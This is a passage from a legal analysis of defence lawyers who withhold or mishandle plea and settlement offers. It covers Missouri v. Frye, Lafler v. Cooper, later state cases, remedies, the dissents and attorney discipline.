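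The judge was another obstacle for Frye, since he had rejected the prosecutor's felony recommendation and sent Frye to prison. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg inferred that the judge would surely have rejected the more generous misdemeanor deal too. Frye's lawyer, Emmett Queener, replied that a judge has more freedom with an open plea than with an agreement between the parties, but he admitted he had no proof that the judge would have accepted the 90-day sentence.

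Justice Ginsburg's inference seems reasonable but not conclusive. The misdemeanor deal offered a lesser charge but involved 90 days in jail instead of ten. A judge who thought ten days and possible probation were too little for a repeat offender might have accepted 90 days.

Frye would have been better off if the misdemeanor plea had gone through, because the judge could not have imposed more than a year even if he had ignored the recommended 90 days. The felony offer would not have helped Frye, because the prosecutor made the same recommendation in March and the judge refused to follow it. The Missouri court noted in 2010 that Frye would be "hard pressed" to show prejudice if the prosecutor had offered only a recommendation on the felony, which the judge could disregard.

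Uncertainty accumulates over these steps. Suppose that a defendant had a 90% chance of accepting an offer, that the prosecutor then had a 60% chance of keeping to it, and that the judge then had a 60% chance of approving it. Each step was more likely than not, but the chance of all three was:

0.90 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.324, or about 32%

The Court did not put a number on "reasonable probability", so it is unclear whether 32% would be enough. Justice Kennedy expected courts to be able to apply the standard. In a passage reproduced in Case Clips' *Missouri v. Fry* (2012), a digest for Indiana judges, he assumed that prosecutors and judges know "the boundaries of acceptable plea bargains and sentences". A court could then ask whether a particular event, such as a new arrest, would normally have led the prosecutor to withdraw the offer or the judge to reject it. The four dissenters thought this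 was guesswork.

### What happened on remand

The Supreme Court agreed that Frye's lawyer had performed deficiently and that Frye would probably have accepted the offer. But it set aside the Missouri court's decision in his favour because that court had not considered whether the prosecutor would have kept to the offer and the judge would have accepted it. Whether they were free to back out depended on Missouri law, so the justices returned the case to the state court, noting that the new charge gave "reason to doubt" Frye's claim.

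In *Frye v. State* (2013), the Missouri Court of Appeals held that, under Missouri law, the prosecutor could have withdrawn the offer even after Frye accepted it, until the judge accepted the plea, and that the judge could have refused the agreement. Frye conceded both points. But the judge could not have accepted the agreement and then turned the misdemeanor back into a felony, because only the prosecutor controls the charge.

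The state asked the appeals court to end the case by finding that the deal would have collapsed. The court said it could not, because the lower court had made no findings on this and an appeals court may only review such findings. It also noted that Frye's new charge came after the offers expired, and that the record did not show whether the prosecutor or the judge knew about the charge when Frye pleaded guilty or was sentenced. The court sent the case back to the lower court and said that Frye should have a hearing if he asked for one.

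No later ruling in the case seems to be readily available, so whether Frye ever won is uncertain. In any case, a three-year sentence imposed in May 2008 would normally have ended in 2011, before the Supreme Court heard the case.

### Formal offers in later cases

The Supreme Court could assume that Frye's prosecutor had made an offer because the letter was in the file, but other defendants have to prove that there was one. In *State v. Alfredson* (2014), a Nebraska man convicted of sexual assault and false imprisonment said that his lawyer had failed to disclose a plea offer. Justia's case summary describes the offer as "alleged." The trial court rejected his claim after a hearing. The Nebraska Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Frye* and upheld the decision against him.

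A judge often can't tell from the documents alone whether a lawyer conveyed a plea offer. In September 2012 the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware rejected most of a federal prisoner's complaints about his conviction without holding a hearing, but it ordered one on his claim that his lawyer had failed to communicate a formal plea offer.

Courts distinguished real offers from casual discussion before *Frye*. In *Williams v. Arn* (Counsel Stack), a federal court in Ohio held in 1985 that a lawyer who fails to report a "bona fide offer" of reduced charges denies the client effective assistance. "Bona fide" may describe such offers better than "formal", since a prosecutor can make a serious offer without writing it down.

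According to the State Bar of Michigan's *People v. Curtsinger* (2026), the Michigan Court of Appeals held in March 2026 that a defendant convicted of manslaughter had not shown ineffective assistance in connection with his rejection of an "informal plea offer" from the trial court, not the prosecutor. The case doesn't settle what "informal" means. Because the defendant knew about the offer, the court also did not have to decide whether a lawyer may keep an informal offer secret.

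When an offer is plainly formal, a lawyer has little room to argue that the client was better off not knowing. LexPlug's *Helmedach v. Commissioner of Correction* describes a Connecticut lawyer who received a formal, favourable offer during trial and deliberately withheld it until the client had testified. The lawyer thought the delay would protect the client's emotional well-being and had reason to believe the offer would stay open. The court held that this was ineffective assistance because the decision belonged to the client and the lawyer had no right to take it over out of paternalism.

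*Helmedach* addresses a lawyer's delay in reporting a plea offer, a situation *Frye* did not cover because Frye's lawyer had not reported the offers before they expired. The Connecticut lawyer in *Helmedach* meant to be kind by waiting until after the client testified. But the delay was risky, because a prosecutor has less reason to keep an offer open if the client testifies badly.

### Proving that the defendant would have accepted

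At the argument in *Frye*, Justice Samuel Alito predicted that prejudice would be easy to show. He thought a defendant who missed a five-year deal and received 20 years after a trial would always have a good case. Under later decisions, prejudice has been harder to show than he predicted, especially for defendants who said they were innocent.

Abdullah Alkhalidi was serving 65 years in Indiana for murder, robbery and theft when he won a new trial. The Indiana Lawyer's *7th Circuit rejects convicted killer's habeas petition over uncommunicated plea deal* reports that he, his lawyer and the prosecutor met before that trial to discuss a plea, and that the prosecutor then sent an offer with a strict deadline. The offer would have let Alkhalidi plead guilty to robbery and theft but not murder. He went to trial and was again sentenced to 65 years.

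Alkhalidi had stronger evidence than most defendants in one respect. Before his second trial began, while asking the court to remove his lawyer, he complained that the lawyer had not told him about the offer, so he hadn't invented the complaint after losing. But at the same hearing he said that he was dissatisfied with the deal, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Alkhalidi v. Neal* (2020). The Indiana courts denied relief, partly because of his claims of innocence, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the result in *Abdullah Alkhalidi v. Ron Neal* (2020).

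The decision is harsh, given the gap between a robbery sentence and 65 years. Defendants commonly complain about an offer before accepting it, and a man who hasn't discussed a deal with his lawyer may not realize how good it is. Still, what he said before trial was better evidence of what he wanted than anything he could say after the verdict.

A Michigan case from December 2025 shows how a defendant who knows about an offer can undermine his own claim. On the first day of trial, the prosecutor offered a plea with a short deadline. The defendant hesitated, asked questions and kept denying the prosecutor's allegations. The offer expired, and the trial court declined to go ahead with the plea. The State Bar of Michigan's *People v. Bruining* (2026) reports that a divided appeals court found no ineffective assistance.

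*Bruining* illustrates a difficulty in all withheld-offer cases, though it was not one itself. Courts look for signs that the defendant was ready to admit guilt, but defendants who still hope for a better deal or don't fully understand the current offer tend to keep denying guilt. A client whose lawyer hid the offer also never had a reason to say that he would plead guilty. If courts treat his earlier denials as decisive, the lawyer's failure to convey the offer, which is the basis of the client's claim, also helps defeat it.

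Another panel of the same court reached a different result that month. In the State Bar of Michigan's *People v. Thomas* (2026), the defendant faced a felonious assault charge but was convicted of the more serious crime of assault with intent to do great bodily harm. He testified that he had not known about a 25-year term. The trial court found his lawyer ineffective, vacated the conviction and restored the original charge so that he could reconsider pleading guilty to it. The appeals court affirmed, noting that his testimony supported the finding.

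The defendant in *Thomas* complained about missing information on the sentence, not a withheld offer. His case is useful because the appeals court gave weight to the kind of testimony that the federal court had distrusted in *Johnson*. The trial judge had already ruled in his favour, which helped because appeals courts usually defer to a judge who has heard the evidence. That deference can also hurt a defendant. In June 2026 the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld a trial judge's refusal to grant a new trial to a man who said his lawyer had failed to give him information about a plea offer, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *People v. Gilliam* (2026).

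Some claims fail on procedural grounds before a court decides whether the defendant would have accepted the offer. In April 2026, the Missouri court that had heard Frye's appeals rejected LeRyan Lewis's claim that his lawyer had not adequately communicated a plea offer. The only reason in its short order, available on FindLaw, is that Lewis had not preserved the claim for appeal.

Arizona's supreme court has been more lenient about procedure. Soar's *Arizona Supreme Court failure to inform defendant of plea offer* describes the case of Michael Traverso, whose lawyer almost entirely failed to communicate an offer. The court held that such a failure can affect a right so personal that a defendant loses the claim only by knowingly and voluntarily giving it up himself. A defendant who left the claim out of an earlier challenge might still be able to raise it. This makes sense especially for withheld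 offers, because the defendant may not have known about the offer when he filed the first challenge.

### When the judge refuses a renewed offer

Most courts can only guess whether a judge would have approved the lost plea bargain, but in *State v. Rose* (Montana, 2017, on Justia), a judge had to decide. A federal court had found that Rose's lawyer failed to tell him about a plea offer, and under its order the state offered him an equivalent deal. The Montana trial judge rejected the new agreement because Rose had been unwilling to accept responsibility when the prosecutor made the original offer. The Montana Supreme Court upheld that decision and did not let Rose withdraw his guilty plea.

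Rose had won the federal claim that Alkhalidi lost, but his earlier attitude still counted against him, this time with the judge who had to approve the deal. The reasoning is uncomfortable, as in the acceptance cases, because Rose didn't know about the offer and so could not have known that admitting responsibility might get him a lighter sentence.

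## Lafler v. Cooper, remedies and the dissents

A defendant who proves that he lost a plea bargain because of his lawyer still needs a remedy, and by then the offer has usually expired. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed remedies in *Lafler v. Cooper*, which it decided on the same day as *Frye* and by the same five-to-four vote. Courts now cite *Lafler* in disputes over withheld offers, although Anthony Cooper knew about his offers and refused them because of his lawyer's bad advice.

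### The offers Cooper refused

On 25 March 2003, Cooper pointed a gun toward Kali Mundy's head and fired. He missed, then chased her and kept shooting. He hit her in the buttock, hip and abdomen, but she survived. Michigan charged him with assault with intent to murder and three other offences.

Prosecutors twice offered to drop two of the charges and recommend 51 to 85 months in prison on the other two. Cooper told the court that he was guilty and willing to accept, but he later rejected both offers, allegedly because his lawyer had convinced him that the prosecution could not prove intent to murder, since the shots had hit Mundy below the waist. On the first day of trial he refused a much worse offer. The jury convicted him on every count, and he received 185 to 360 months, so his minimum sentence was more than 15 years instead of just over four.

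In the Michigan courts, Cooper complained that his lawyer had failed to convey "the benefits of the plea offer", but a lawyer can tell a client about an offer without explaining why it is good.

The Supreme Court did not decide how bad advice must be to violate the Constitution, because the parties conceded that this advice was bad enough. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority as he had in *Frye*, thought it unclear whether the lawyer had misunderstood the law or merely hoped the argument would persuade a jury. He noted that a mistaken prediction about a trial is not necessarily deficient performance. A lawyer who conveys an offer but misjudges it may therefore have a defence unavailable to one who never conveys it.

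### Whether a fair trial cures the error

Michigan and the federal government argued that Cooper had suffered no prejudice because a jury had convicted him at a fair trial. In their view, the Sixth Amendment right to counsel exists only to keep trials fair. Justice Kennedy replied that the right covers every critical stage of a prosecution, including those before trial, and that the Court asks whether a trial cured the particular error. He wrote that Cooper's trial had "caused the injury from the error" instead of curing the lawyer's bad advice. The Third Circuit had rejected the same fair-trial argument from New Jersey thirty years earlier, in *Caruso*.

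Michigan also argued that Cooper had not lost anything he was entitled to, since nobody has a right to a plea offer. Justice Kennedy thought this was irrelevant once a prosecutor had made an offer. He drew a comparison with appeals, where defendants have a right to a competent lawyer even though the Constitution does not require states to allow appeals. The comparison isn't exact, because a state that allows appeals can't cancel one halfway through, whereas a prosecutor can often withdraw an offer. The prejudice test accounts for this difference by requiring the defendant to show a reasonable probability that the prosecutor would not have withdrawn the offer.

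Michigan also argued that the verdict was reliable. The majority answered that the Court had previously granted relief after reliable trials when lawyers had failed to assert their clients' rights. It also quoted the law professor Stephanos Bibas, who likens the sentence after a trial to the sticker price of a car, which only an ill-advised buyer would regard as normal. If nearly every other defendant gets a lighter sentence by pleading guilty, a defendant who gets the full sentence because of his lawyer's mistake has lost something, even if that sentence is lawful.

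### Resentencing or a renewed offer

In earlier plea cases before the Supreme Court, defendants wanted to undo their guilty pleas. Werner (2021) points out in *Pleading with the Past* that Frye and Cooper instead wanted to accept bargains that had lapsed or that they had rejected. The justices foresaw the difficulty and, when they agreed to hear Cooper's case, added the question of what remedy, "if any", a defendant should receive if his later conviction and sentence were constitutionally sound (*Lafler v. Cooper*, 2011).

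Lower courts had already tried several remedies. According to Turner (2013), in *Effective Remedies for Ineffective Assistance*, they most often gave the defendant the benefit of the lost bargain, and next most often a new trial. A new trial makes little sense for a defendant who is complaining that he went to trial instead of taking a plea. An Iowa court observed in 1986 that "[o]ne more fair trial, or even a series of them" would not restore the lost chance.

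*Lafler v. Cooper* ruled out new trials for such defendants. The remedy must fit the injury and, according to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, must not give the defendant a windfall or waste the resources the state properly spent on the prosecution. The available remedy depends on how the offer differed from the result.

Suppose a lawyer hides an offer of five years for pleading guilty to robbery, and the client goes to trial, is convicted of the same robbery, and gets 20 years. Because only the sentence differs, the judge can hold a hearing on whether the client would have accepted the offer. If the client shows a reasonable probability that he would have, the judge may impose the five years, leave the 20 in place, or choose a term in between.

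Resentencing may not be enough if the hidden offer was for a lesser charge, or if the law fixes the sentence after trial. Suppose the lawyer hid an offer of eight years for manslaughter, and the jury convicted the client of murder, which carries a mandatory life sentence. The judge can't impose eight years for murder but may order the prosecutor to make the manslaughter offer again. If the client accepts, the judge decides whether to replace the murder conviction with the plea.

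Prosecutors normally decide whether to bargain at all. But in *State v. Donald* (2000), which Turner quotes, the Arizona Court of Appeals held that a court could order the state to reinstate an offer without violating the separation of powers if the court first held a hearing, let the state present everything relevant, and found the order necessary to make up for the lack of effective counsel.

### Why the judge may leave the conviction in place

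The federal district court had ordered Michigan to carry out the original agreement with Cooper. The Supreme Court thought this was the wrong remedy and required Michigan only to repeat the offer. If Cooper accepted, the state trial judge could vacate all his convictions and resentence him, vacate some of them, or leave the convictions and sentence unchanged.

Even with good advice, Cooper would have needed a judge's approval for his plea agreement. Michigan's court rules let a judge reject an agreement that includes a particular sentence, and a renewed offer puts the defendant back before a judge with that power. That judge could leave Cooper's convictions and sentence unchanged, though doing so would seem to take away what he had just won. The Court said the judge could consider whether the defendant had earlier been willing to accept responsibility and what had come to light about the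 crime since the offer. It left other factors to later decisions and legislation.

Turner objects that this can count the same facts against a defendant twice. To win, the defendant must show a reasonable probability that the judge would have accepted the deal despite, for example, a new arrest. Turner questions the purpose of that showing if the judge can then refuse the renewed deal because of the same arrest.

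One possible answer, which the Court did not give, is that the full bargain would overcompensate many defendants. A reasonable probability can be less than an even chance, as Turner acknowledges. The defendant in the earlier example had a 32% chance that he, the prosecutor and the judge would all have gone through with the deal. If 32% is enough, and every defendant in his position gets the full bargain, about two thirds of them will do better than they would have with competent lawyers. But courts don't discount other remedies for bad lawyering. A defendant whose lawyer ruined his trial gets a whole new trial, even if he had only a modest chance of acquittal.

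Turner would let judges consider new facts only if they would have emerged without the lawyer's mistake. Suppose that a witness at trial reveals that the defendant sold far more drugs than the prosecutor had known. If the defendant would have pleaded guilty but for the mistake, the witness would never have testified, so the judge should ignore the testimony. But if a probation officer would have discovered the larger quantity while preparing a sentencing report, the judge may take it into account. The Connecticut Supreme Court drew much the same distinction in *Ebron* (2012).

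Connecticut and 18 other states wanted judges to be able to consider any facts that emerged at trial, so that the punishment would fit the crime. Turner replies that prosecutors give up that aim whenever they bargain. Her rule suits withheld offers particularly well, because the client did not knowingly choose the trial that exposed the new facts.

A prosecutor may also have lost something that a renewed offer can't restore. In *Titlow*, the state offered a plea bargain partly in return for testimony against the defendant's aunt in a murder trial. The bargain collapsed, and a jury acquitted the aunt. A federal appeals court allowed the trial judge to consider the state's loss in choosing a remedy. Turner thinks that was a mistake, because the Sixth Amendment protects defendants, not prosecutors. The Supreme Court reviewed the case in 2013, but according to the headline of an analysis listed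 on SCOTUSblog's *Burt v. Titlow* page, the justices said more about federal review of state convictions than about plea bargaining.

It is unclear how the trial judge's discretion affected Cooper, because no record of his final sentence seems to be readily available. The federal district judge Denise Page Hood, who had conditionally granted his petition in *Cooper v. Lafler* (2009), took up the case again in her *Opinion and Order on Remand from the United States Court of Appeals*. When the Supreme Court ruled, nine years had passed since the shooting, almost two years more than the 85-month maximum in the offers he had refused.

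### A withheld offer that the prosecutor had to renew

Michigan's courts later applied the remedy to an offer that a lawyer had withheld, as *People of the State of Michigan v Juan T. Walker* (Cameron, 2019) recounts. In September 2001, a prosecutor offered Walker 25 to 50 years for second-degree murder, plus two years for a firearm offence, but his lawyer did not tell him. A jury convicted Walker of first-degree murder and the firearm offence, and he received life without parole plus the two years.

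Walker challenged his conviction in 2011. The trial court eventually found that his lawyer had been ineffective and ordered the prosecutor to repeat the offer. Walker pleaded guilty to second-degree murder, and the court resentenced him to 25 to 50 years, plus the additional two years.

The prosecutor appealed. In 2017 the Michigan Court of Appeals restored the life sentence because it thought Walker had not shown a reasonable probability that he would have accepted the offer. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2018, deferring to the judge who had presided over both the trial and the later hearing. The Court of Appeals then upheld Walker's relief in May 2019, almost 18 years after the offer. In *People of Michigan v. Juan T Walker*, the Michigan Supreme Court declined to review the case again, with one justice dissenting.

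The last issue in the case was whether Walker could rely on *Lafler*, since his conviction had become final in 2005. Courts generally don't apply new rules of criminal procedure to closed cases. The Court of Appeals held that *Lafler* did not create a new rule because it only applied the existing *Strickland* test to another set of facts.

Scholars and practitioners disagree about whether *Lafler* and *Frye* announced a new rule, according to LLRX's *Negotiating Justice* (2013). In *Lafler v. Cooper and AEDPA* (2012), King argues that the two decisions "broke new ground" by holding for the first time that losing a favourable plea deal can violate the right to counsel. A rule counts as old only if all reasonable jurists would have recognized it beforehand, and the four dissents in *Lafler* make that harder to argue.

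Still, the Michigan court's answer follows from how the Supreme Court treated Cooper's case. Under the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 (AEDPA), a federal court can overturn a state court's legal ruling only if the ruling conflicts with clearly established federal law or applies that law unreasonably. The majority held that Cooper met this requirement, which would be hard to explain if the rule in his case were new.

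A case before the Michigan Court of Appeals (2015) also shows a limit on renewed offers. The trial judge had ordered the prosecutor to repeat an offer, but the agreed sentence was below the 25-year minimum that state law set for the crime. If no judge could lawfully have accepted the deal, the defendant may have lost nothing by refusing it, unless she could show that the prosecutor would have offered a lawful alternative.

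### The dissents

Justice Antonin Scalia felt strongly enough about both decisions to read a summary of his dissents from the bench, according to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*. In *Frye*, the other three dissenters joined his opinion. He argued that Frye had lost only the chance to accept a bargain he had no right to, since the prosecutor could still have withdrawn it. He also thought the case should have ended once Frye had admitted his guilt and nobody claimed that his lawyer had misinformed him about the plea he did enter.

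Justice Scalia made a similar argument in *Lafler*. Cooper had received a full trial, a unanimous verdict and the sentence Michigan law prescribed, and Scalia thought the result "wonderfully just". He regarded plea bargaining as a necessary evil that often lets guilty people serve less time than they deserve. He wrote that the majority had turned it into a constitutional entitlement, as if the state were "a conscientious casino-operator" who must give every player a fair chance to beat the house.

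It is hard to see Cooper, who repeatedly shot at a fleeing woman, as the victim of an injustice, but the prosecutor had been willing to recommend 51 to 85 months. The majority took this as evidence that the prosecution considered such a sentence consistent with the sound administration of justice. In *Frye*, the majority went further and quoted the view that longer sentences exist largely for bargaining purposes. The casino comparison also leaves out why Cooper and Frye missed their bargains. Their extra time came from their lawyers' mistakes, not from a prosecutor's decision that they deserved longer sentences.

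Justice Scalia had a stronger objection to the prejudice test, which he called "retrospective crystal-ball gazing posing as legal analysis". Prosecutors and judges have wide discretion over plea bargains, and he doubted that courts could determine how they would have used it. Walker's case partly supports him, since courts looking at the same record disagreed on even the first question, whether the defendant would have accepted the offer. However, *Strickland* already requires judges to guess how trials would have gone with better lawyers.

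He also asked whether a lawyer could still build a reputation as a hard bargainer by advising clients to refuse all but the best offers. The majority left that question open. The question matters less when a lawyer withholds an offer, because a hard bargainer can report an offer and then advise the client to refuse it.

Justice Scalia called the remedy "unheard-of and quite absurd". He saw no reason to make Michigan repeat the original offer and Cooper accept it if a court had already found that Cooper would have accepted it. He thought the procedure was "camouflage" for letting a trial judge choose any remedy, including none. He suspected that the majority hesitated to give Cooper a full remedy because it knew, deep down, that nobody had violated his rights.

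Justice Alito, dissenting separately in *Lafler v. Cooper* (2012), agreed that the remedy exposed the decision's weakness. If losing the bargain violated Cooper's rights, the only logical remedy was to give him the bargain, but Justice Alito thought that would often be seriously unjust. He would not let courts order a renewed offer if important new information about the defendant's guilt had emerged, or if the refusal had led the state to spend substantial resources.

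The exception for new information is reasonable if it covers only facts that would have come out anyway. The exception for resources is much harder to defend. Turner cites Donald Dripps, another law professor, who points out that every trial uses substantial resources, so the exception would leave almost nobody with a remedy.

Turner agrees with the dissenters that a violation of the right to counsel calls for a full remedy. But she concludes that courts should normally restore the lost bargain, whereas the dissenters concluded that there had been no violation. Her position is more consistent than the majority's, although it requires courts to give a defendant the whole bargain even when they are unsure he would have received it.

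In his *Frye* dissent, Justice Scalia suggested that a legislature could deal with these mistakes more precisely, perhaps by penalizing the lawyers who make them. This has some appeal, because a renewed offer burdens a prosecutor who did nothing wrong. Professional discipline might also deter other lawyers from withholding offers, but it would not shorten the client's sentence.

Suing the lawyer would rarely help the client either. According to Turner, most states require a convicted defendant who sues for malpractice to prove that he was innocent. A defendant who says he should have had the chance to plead guilty can hardly prove his innocence. She also argues that the state should bear the cost of a remedy because it has a duty to provide competent counsel.

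### How often the claims succeed

Michigan warned that a ruling for Cooper would lead a great many prisoners to challenge their convictions. Justice Kennedy answered that courts had recognized such claims for more than 30 years without being overwhelmed. Some commentators worried that a lawyer and client would collude, refusing a plea offer in the hope of an acquittal and blaming the lawyer for the refusal if they lost. Turner cites Darryl Brown's reply that the client would have to spend years in prison waiting for a ruling that would probably go against him, and the lawyer would have to deceive a court.

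Turner counted 174 claims of this kind that state and federal courts decided, at least partly on the merits, in the year after *Lafler*. Only 14, or about 8%, reached the remedy stage, and just two of those came from state prisoners seeking relief in federal court. She left out 21 cases still awaiting a decision after courts had ordered hearings. Of 11 others that ended soon after that year, one succeeded.

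Her count covers bad advice as well as withheld offers, so it doesn't show how often claims about withheld offers succeed. It also leaves out petitions that courts dismissed on procedural grounds, which means the success rate for everyone who filed must have been lower. And reaching the remedy stage did not guarantee a shorter sentence.

The low rate is good evidence against a flood of successful claims, but weaker evidence that few lawyers withhold offers, because clients who never learn of an offer don't file claims over it. Turner thinks withheld offers are rare, partly because defence lawyers have more reason to push clients into pleading guilty than to forget an offer. She relies on work by Albert Alschuler in 1975 and by Bibas in 2004, who noted that overworked lawyers benefit from settling cases quickly. That argument is plausible for lawyers who want to avoid a trial, but it doesn't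 rule out neglect, which seems to be why Frye's lawyer failed to convey the offers.

Law professors have disagreed about how much the decisions achieved. One told *The New York Times* that they were the greatest revolution in criminal justice since *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the 1963 case that gave poor defendants a right to a lawyer. Alschuler called them "Two Small Band-Aids for a Festering Wound" in the title of an article. If the usual danger is pressure to plead guilty, as his earlier work suggests, a right to hear about plea offers addresses only a small part of it. A post from Marquette University Law School also calls the holdings narrow and says it is surprising that Justice Scalia bothered to protest.

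Bibas welcomed the decisions for applying the Sixth Amendment to plea bargaining, but he looked mainly to reforms outside the courts to improve plea bargaining. He thought judges were understandably sceptical of defendants who had lost at trial and then said they would have pleaded guilty.

Jenny Roberts, in an article Turner also cites, was more confident that courts could judge such claims. Investigations and witness interviews don't appear in the court record either, yet judges routinely assess a lawyer's work on them by hearing from the lawyer and the client. Roberts is right that this problem of proof is not unique to plea bargaining. But she also noted that many defendants will finish their sentences before they can win. A remedy after conviction is of little use to them even if the court believes them, which strengthens Bibas's case for preventing the mistake.

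### Written offers and questions in court

The majority in *Frye* suggested precautions, partly to protect prosecutors and courts from invented claims. The parties can document a formal offer and what happened to it. States can require prosecutors to put offers in writing. A court can put an offer on the record before a guilty plea or trial.

Turner reports that by 2013 prosecutors were putting more of their offers in writing and some were placing them on the record. A few states had begun to require written offers. She thought this would be harder to arrange in state courts, where lawyers handle more cases and bargain quickly and informally, and another commentator thought it impractical to write down every offer. California limited its civil rule to written offers because of a similar objection. But a prosecutor can send a short email once the terms are settled and doesn't need to write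 down every remark made during negotiations.

Putting a plea offer in writing proves that the prosecutor made it, which is often the first thing in dispute, but does not ensure that the defendant sees it in time, as Frye's case shows.

A judge can ask the defendant directly about offers in open court, with his lawyer present. The no-contact rule keeps the prosecutor from writing to the defendant, but it doesn't stop the judge from asking him questions. In *Kates v. United States* (1996), a federal court in Pennsylvania suggested a "pre-colloquy colloquy", in which the government would tell the defendant about any offers and their legal consequences. Turner describes a proposal by Susan Klein, a law professor, that the judge meet both sides before any guilty plea and ask whether the government had made an offer, what it broadly contained, and what sentence to expect with and without it.

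Courts can also check later claims against these conversations. In *Ray v. United States* (2013), a federal prisoner said he had not known he could get life in prison if he lost at trial. The court dismissed his claim because the prosecutor had discussed the possible penalties at a pretrial conference.

Some jurisdictions bar judges from taking part in plea negotiations, but Turner says that most do not interpret that ban as preventing a judge from asking about offers. A judge who describes an offer too favorably could pressure a defendant into accepting it, but can reduce that risk by asking only whether the defendant knows the terms and has discussed them with his lawyer.

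The judge also has to ask the question early enough. Asking at Frye's next hearing would have been too late to save his offers. But if Frye had learned about them even right before he pleaded guilty, he could have asked for a new lawyer or had his lawyer try to get the misdemeanor offer back.

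## Discipline and damages for withheld settlement offers

A civil client whose lawyer hid a settlement offer can seek discipline or damages, but has no conviction to reopen and cannot get a court to order the opponent to repeat the offer. A disciplinary complaint can lead to reprimand, suspension or disbarment, and a lawyer can be suspended even if the client came out ahead by missing the offer. In a malpractice suit, the client can claim what the offer would have paid, but the claim fails if missing the offer caused no loss.

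### How clients find out

Some clients learn of an offer while trying to find out why their case has stalled. Hydro-Dynamics, a textile manufacturer in Arizona, lost money in a power failure in 1981 and demanded $20,172.17 from the electricity company. Hydro-Dynamics refused an offer of $3,455 and hired the office of H. Louis Hiser, which led it to expect substantially more. After many phone calls and assurances, Hydro-Dynamics contacted the electricity company itself in 1983 and learned that the company had withdrawn its offer. According to the Arizona Supreme Court's 1991 decision in Hiser's disciplinary case, the owner of Hydro-Dynamics testified that Hiser had also rejected a second offer, of $8,500, without telling him.

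*In the Matter of David Romano Isola* (State Bar Court of California, 2022) concerned a lawyer who represented the Hahn family, former operators of a dry-cleaning business on contaminated land in New Jersey. Isola met Gregory Hahn once, in May 2011, and did not contact him again for nearly six years. In that time the landowners sued the Hahns over the clean-up, and Isola defended the suit and negotiated a settlement without telling the family they had been sued. The landowners' lawyer eventually mentioned the suit to Peter Kim, who was representing Gregory in a separate dispute about the lease, and Kim told Gregory.

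Clients may also complain years after an offer was withheld. The Louisiana Supreme Court's *In re Elbert* (1997) concerns three women who hired T. Kenneth Elbert after a car accident. In June 1989 the other driver's insurer offered them $1,800 each, but Elbert did not tell them. He also did not tell them that a court had dismissed their lawsuit in 1990. One of the women, Carol Scott, complained to the disciplinary authorities in January 1995, more than five years after the offer.

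After Frank Rizzo, the injured Philadelphia police officer, went to trial, his past and present lawyers argued over the fee before Judge Marshall, who had presided. She criticized how Barton Haines had handled the settlement talks and returned $50,000 of the fee money to Rizzo. Rizzo might have learned from her findings about the settlement figure Haines had withheld, but according to Stout, Haines persuaded him to hand over the $50,000 without having shown him the findings.

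Judge Marshall's order shows that a trial judge can act without waiting for a disciplinary case. The New York Legal Ethics Reporter notes that the judge in *Abraham v. Volkswagen* also did so by granting the carmaker's motion for sanctions.

### Who brings the charge and what they must prove

A client's complaint may start a disciplinary case, but disciplinary authorities prosecute it. In California, State Bar prosecutors file the charges, a hearing judge tries them, and either side can appeal to the State Bar Court's Review Department. In Arizona the State Bar files the complaint, and in New York a grievance committee presents the case. A court with authority over the state's lawyers then imposes the sanction.

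Both California and Arizona require clear and convincing evidence to discipline a lawyer. In California, that means evidence that leaves no substantial doubt, and the lawyer gets the benefit of any reasonable doubt. This is stricter than the standard in a malpractice suit, where the client need only show that their claims are more likely true than not.

The lawyers in these cases made the prosecutors' work easier. Hiser and Elbert never answered the charges, so the authorities treated the charges as admitted. Isola conceded that he had failed to keep his clients informed, although he denied that he had to report the earlier written offers. None of the three claimed to have told the client about the offer in an unrecorded telephone call, a defence that would be much harder to disprove.

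On the settlement offers, the California prosecutors had to show only that Isola received them in writing and didn't promptly pass them on. Isola pointed out that he had kept the Hahns' insurer, Travelers, informed about the settlement. The State Bar Court of California found this irrelevant because Travelers was not his client.

The prosecutors also did not have to show harm, and Isola's clients, the Hahns, did well in the settlement. They agreed to a judgment for the $1.5 million the landowners had asked for, but the landowners could collect it only from insurance. The family paid nothing and got a full release, and Gregory approved the final agreement. The court still upheld the charge over the earlier offers.

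Harm matters more when a court chooses the sanction. The Arizona court used the American Bar Association's *Standards for Imposing Lawyer Sanctions*, under which a court considers the duty the lawyer broke, his state of mind, the actual or potential injury, and any aggravating or mitigating facts. Because potential injury counts, the court did not have to decide whether Hydro-Dynamics would have accepted $8,500 (about 42% of its demand), a question that could have decided a malpractice suit.

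### Sanctions in six cases

The sanctions in six civil cases range from a 30-day suspension to disbarment. Besides those of Hiser, Elbert and Isola, the cases are the New York Appellate Division's *In re Wess* (1983) and two from the Washington Supreme Court, *In re Disciplinary Proceeding Against Van Camp* (2011) and *In re Disciplinary Proceeding Against Pfefer* (2015).

| Lawyer and year | Withheld offer | Other misconduct | Sanction |
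|---|---|---|---|
| Wess, 1983 | One offer, amount not stated | Let seven clients' claims expire, ignored clients' questions, did not cooperate with investigators | One-year suspension |
| Hiser, 1991 | $8,500 | Neglected the claim, sued without the client's consent, left an estate unsettled for years | Suspension for six months and a day |
| Elbert, 1997 | $1,800 for each of three clients | Lost the file, abandoned the appeal, hid the dismissal | One-year suspension with six months deferred, then two years' probation |
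| Van Camp, 2011 | Numerous offers | Prolonged the case, exaggerated his hours to justify his fee | Disbarment |
| Pfefer, 2015 | One offer, amount not stated | Missed court deadlines, hid the dismissal, withdrew without notice | Six-month suspension |
| Isola, 2022 | Written offers of about $1.5 million | Told his clients nothing for nearly six years | 30-day suspension, as recommended to the state's supreme court |

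The states applied different rules to lawyers who failed to report offers. Arizona's hearing committee applied the state's new Rules of Professional Conduct to Hiser, but his conduct predated them, so the court used the older Code and treated his failure to report the $8,500 as neglect of a legal matter. Louisiana charged Elbert under Rule 1.4, on communication. California had a rule specifically about offers, the predecessor of today's Rule 1.4.1, and charged Isola separately under a statute that requires lawyers to report significant developments.

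Pfefer's client may have lost the most from a single withheld offer. The court dismissed her personal injury claim because he missed deadlines. The opponent still offered to settle, according to NWSidebar's *Recent Washington Supreme Court Decision*, but Pfefer didn't tell her. He later had the case reinstated but then withdrew "effective immediately". The court dismissed the case again, and the time limit for suing expired six days later. The offer may have been her last chance to get money from the other side.

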